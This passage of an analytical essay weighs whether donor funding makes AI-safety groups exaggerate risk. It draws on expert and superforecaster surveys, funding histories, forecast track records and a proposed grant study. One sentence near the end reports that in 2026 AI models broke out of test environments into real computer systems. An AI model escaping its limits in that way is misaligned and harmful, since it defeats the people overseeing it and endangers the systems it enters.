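AI Impacts itself receives such money. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* names Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds among the group's backers, and reports complaints about the 2023 round of its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

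If sceptics like Dietterich refuse to take the survey and worried people accept, the results will be too pessimistic. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered them $50 each and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% responded, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit over the questions on extinction.

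Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else. These respondents are unlikely to have built careers on the subject, or to have answered the survey to spread alarm about it. The median had also been 5% in 2016 and 2022, while the field's funding multiplied.

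The wording is a bigger problem than the response rate. The survey randomly gave people one of three versions of its main extinction question:

- The broadest version asked about extinction or similar disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", with no deadline.
- A second version counted only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.
- The remaining version counted only the next 100 years.

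The broadest version of the question includes everything in the other two, so consistent forecasters would give it the highest number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that its median in 2023 was 5%, while one of the narrower versions got 10%. Different people answered each version, but the groups were large, so the respondents probably weren't calculating very carefully. The 10% result may also explain why the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI quote such different figures for what experts believe.

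Other ways of asking can change the answer far more. Grace cites a 2023 experiment that gave people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), before asking for extinction risks as "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than when they gave percentages. Grace replies that this has been seen only once, and that a respondent who meant a tiny number would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but a 5% estimate that can shrink so much when the question is asked differently is a poor basis for comparing AI with other dangers.

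Grace says that funding for work like this survey has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone. This makes it unlikely that the team distorts its results to keep a grant. But funding is easy to find partly because donors like the question about extinction. They can influence what the public hears about researchers' opinions just by paying someone to ask it every year.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers that a University College London team ran in the summer of 2024. One open question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Of the 4,260 researchers in the final sample, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

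Both surveys can be right, even though they seem to conflict. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. Campaigners can fairly say that many researchers take extinction seriously, but not that researchers consider it the most important issue in AI, let alone in the world.

The two teams have also argued about the response rate to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which the London team reports as 7.6% and AI Impacts as 4%. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey and 4,260 were included in the analysis. The higher figure counts everyone who started, while the lower counts only those whose answers were used. Both are well below the response rate AI Impacts had in 2023. The London team also has views of its own, since its paper criticises AI safety for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate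 ones.

More recent polls suggest that concern has grown, though they measure different things. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey two months earlier, a majority of American national security professionals said the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. Former officials and retired officers don't depend on the Future of Life Institute's money, but *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discloses that this advocacy organisation helped to pay for the survey.

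### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they are known for accurate forecasts on many subjects rather than for studying AI. According to Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risk in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. The AI experts' final estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

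A gap like that is what one would expect if people who fear AI are more likely to become experts on it. One would also expect it if experts knew something the superforecasters didn't. (Rewards for accuracy can't settle the matter, because nobody would be around to collect on a correct forecast of extinction.)

The 2026 results make the second explanation more plausible than it was. The institute asked both groups to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and farming at level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them fell by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more. On one question about harm, the superforecasters are now more worried than the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median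 superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert.

The experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

| Who answered | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
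| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 (Alexander) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | At least 10% |
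| Harvard event audience, 2026, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development is unimpeded | 50% |
| MIRI's leaders | Extinction without an aggressive policy response | Above 90% |

The questions differ too much for an exact ranking, but people more committed to the subject tend to give higher estimates. The Harvard audience shows that this can happen without grants. Its members had simply chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book on extinction, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

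Outsiders give little support to MIRI's forecast, but more to the claim that AI risk is the most important issue. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Someone who rejects MIRI's numbers entirely can therefore still conclude that AI is the most likely cause of a global catastrophe, provided that progress is rapid.

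### People who paid to speak

Several people have lost or risked money by warning about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares, and Jacob Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic. Deliberate exaggeration for profit explains their actions very poorly.

In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers in the industry "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If campaigners were exaggerating on purpose, one would expect them to give lower estimates of the risk in private. Coxon's claim is one person's account of conversations that nobody else can check, and it concerns company employees rather than charities.

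Sacrifice is stronger evidence that a belief is sincere than that it is true, because people also give up fortunes for mistaken causes. The public is also more likely to hear from the departing researchers who are most afraid, since an employee who leaves Anthropic because the danger seems overblown is unlikely to appear on television.

Warning about AI doesn't always harm a career, either. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that same week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist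 and a co-founder of Anthropic, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support tools for slowing development deliberately, but not to slow it yet, so they risked little by signing. Still, they earn their living from AI companies, so charitable grants can't explain why they signed.

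### The Center for AI Policy

If alarming language brought in grants, the Center for AI Policy should have been easy to fund. It started in 2023 to lobby the US Congress for strong safety laws, and in its launch announcement it promised to be "explicit about extinction risk" with policymakers. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block any system with an unsatisfactory audit.

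In 2025 the Center for AI Policy's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that traditional donors had declined to keep it going and that it would have to close unless it found more money within 30 days. By then it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and had never had more than ten full-time employees. The appeal failed, and the last regular newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, included an estimate of what the model bill would cost to implement and a link to Green-Lowe's argument that advocates deserve more funding.

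In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former employee of the center at first attributed its trouble getting funding to funders' opposition to advocacy in general, but people who knew the funders mostly blamed the center itself. It had hired too quickly and put people in unsuitable jobs. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The author came to think these mistakes had mattered more than expected.

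Funders also seemed to set a higher standard for advocacy than for research. A bad research project usually wastes money, whereas a bad lobbyist can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a harmful law. The former employee estimates that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, and thinks funders prefer research because they employ far more researchers than advocates and so know it better.

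The closure counts against the simple theory that funders pay for alarm. It fits better with pressure to sound milder, or with funders preferring research for reasons unrelated to tone. But the center was funded for two years, initially by Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund backed it several times. We can't tell from one badly managed group that lost its funding how donors would have treated a well-managed group with the same message. ControlAI, which is just as blunt, is still operating.

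### Do forecasters ever announce good news?

Some organisations that depend on alarm about AI have published less alarming forecasts, at least about dates, although they should find this hard to do. MIRI's later briefing was less definite about timing than its 2024 one. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo started, became famous in 2025 for a scenario in which AI becomes catastrophic within a few years. At the end of that year, it pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by several years, even though the change was embarrassing for a group known mainly for its dates.

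The group has since moved slightly the other way. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), it says its timelines are a little shorter and its evidence is better, and it promises regular revisions. Publishing revisions in both directions is roughly what an honest forecaster would do. Meanwhile, the group has become more of an advocate. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

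Less alarming estimates of the danger itself are harder to find, and MIRI's wording about extinction grew stronger over the same period. The revisions so far suggest that these groups sometimes admit to being too gloomy, but they concern dates, which can be proved wrong when they pass, and not estimates of the danger, which matter most.

Outside critics have prompted other corrections. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*, after commenters pointed out that it had misdescribed a survey question, which asked people to predict the panel's future judgement. In February 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argued that the institute's blog post made superforecasters sound more confident about AI's progress than the full report did. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, has an interest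 in their not seeming replaceable. But competition for attention would produce headlines stronger than the text beneath them, and this can happen at a research institute as easily as at a campaign group.

### Who has been right so far?

Forecasts about AI's abilities are the easiest to score, and most have underestimated progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

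The result badly surprised both groups, but the experts had given it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on this kind of question should afterwards have put about 79% of that trust in the experts. However, this was only one of the tournament's 172 questions, and it was on a subject the experts knew well.

The next panel was surprised as well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. This doesn't contradict the forecast, but experts who expected it so soon would probably have put the chance by 2040 above 60%.

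The same happened with software. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was more than four fifths of the increase the experts expected by December.

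Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that most of their panel's forecasts fell "far short" of AI company leaders' predictions. Those leaders had an obvious financial interest in rapid progress, but so far they have been more accurate about the pace of progress in mathematics than many neutral observers, so their motive to exaggerate was a poor basis for judging which of these claims would fail.

Warnings are harder to score because many have no date or probability. No event short of extinction could prove or disprove the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. In 2024, MIRI declined to rule out superintelligence within a year or two. Two years later nobody has built it, but MIRI's statement wasn't a prediction that someone would.

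Some narrower warnings have come true. Campaigners said for years that capable AI systems would evade the limits placed on them, and in 2026 models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems. Governments have also reacted sooner than many forecasters expected. In a survey that closed in June, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This would have met the forecast's terms if the models had not already been on the market.

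Sceptics' predictions also remain unresolved. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They may still be right, since solving famous mathematical problems does not show that a system can do every kind of mental work. The break-ins of 2026 also fell far short of the panel's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

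The record counts against the accusation that funded groups invented rapid progress to frighten donors. It doesn't settle whether they exaggerate the consequences of that progress, because a group can be right about how fast AI is advancing and wrong about what will follow.

### The study that is missing

A researcher could test the effect of funding much more directly by comparing what organisations wrote before and after a grant. The obvious difficulty is that AI was improving all the time, so everyone might have become more alarmed. The study would therefore need a comparison group, ideally organisations that applied for similar grants and narrowly missed out:

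effect of the grant = (change among funded groups) − (change among refused groups)

Suppose readers score each organisation's statements from 0 (calm) to 10 (extremely alarmed), and the average rises from 5 to 7 among funded groups and from 5 to 6.5 among groups that were refused funding. Then 1.5 points of the funded groups' increase would have happened without the grants, and the grants would account for the remaining half point.

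Readers scoring the statements shouldn't know who wrote each one, when, or whether its author got the money. They should score probability, severity and urgency separately, since these can move in opposite directions, as they did at MIRI. They would also need to compare statements of the same type, because a group that uses its grant to hire a press officer will publish more press releases, and its average statement will sound more alarmed even if its research papers haven't changed.

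Such a study is large but feasible. If organisations' scores typically change by amounts that vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1² ≈ 63

That makes about 126 organisations. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, but some recipients got more than one, and many grants went to academics who rarely make public statements. Detecting an effect of half a point would take four times as many organisations, which the field may not have.

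The same data could show whether funders favour alarmed applicants. If they do, successful groups will have higher scores than refused groups of equal quality before any money arrives, and those scores needn't change afterwards. A finding of no change after grants would therefore clear funders of altering what groups say, but not of selecting groups that were already alarmed.

Applicants can bias the test by adjusting their language before they apply. Researchers would have to go back a year or more to find statements written without a particular donor in mind, and new organisations may have none. Refused groups also tend to disappear. The Center for AI Policy stopped publishing soon after its money ran out, so a comparison group limited to surviving organisations would exclude it.

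A funder could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random among applicants its staff rate about equally. Any later difference between what the funded and rejected applicants published would then be due to the grant. Coefficient Giving is the only donor that makes enough grants to run such a lottery on a useful scale. It would have to let outsiders see its rejected applications, and someone else would have to pay for the analysis.
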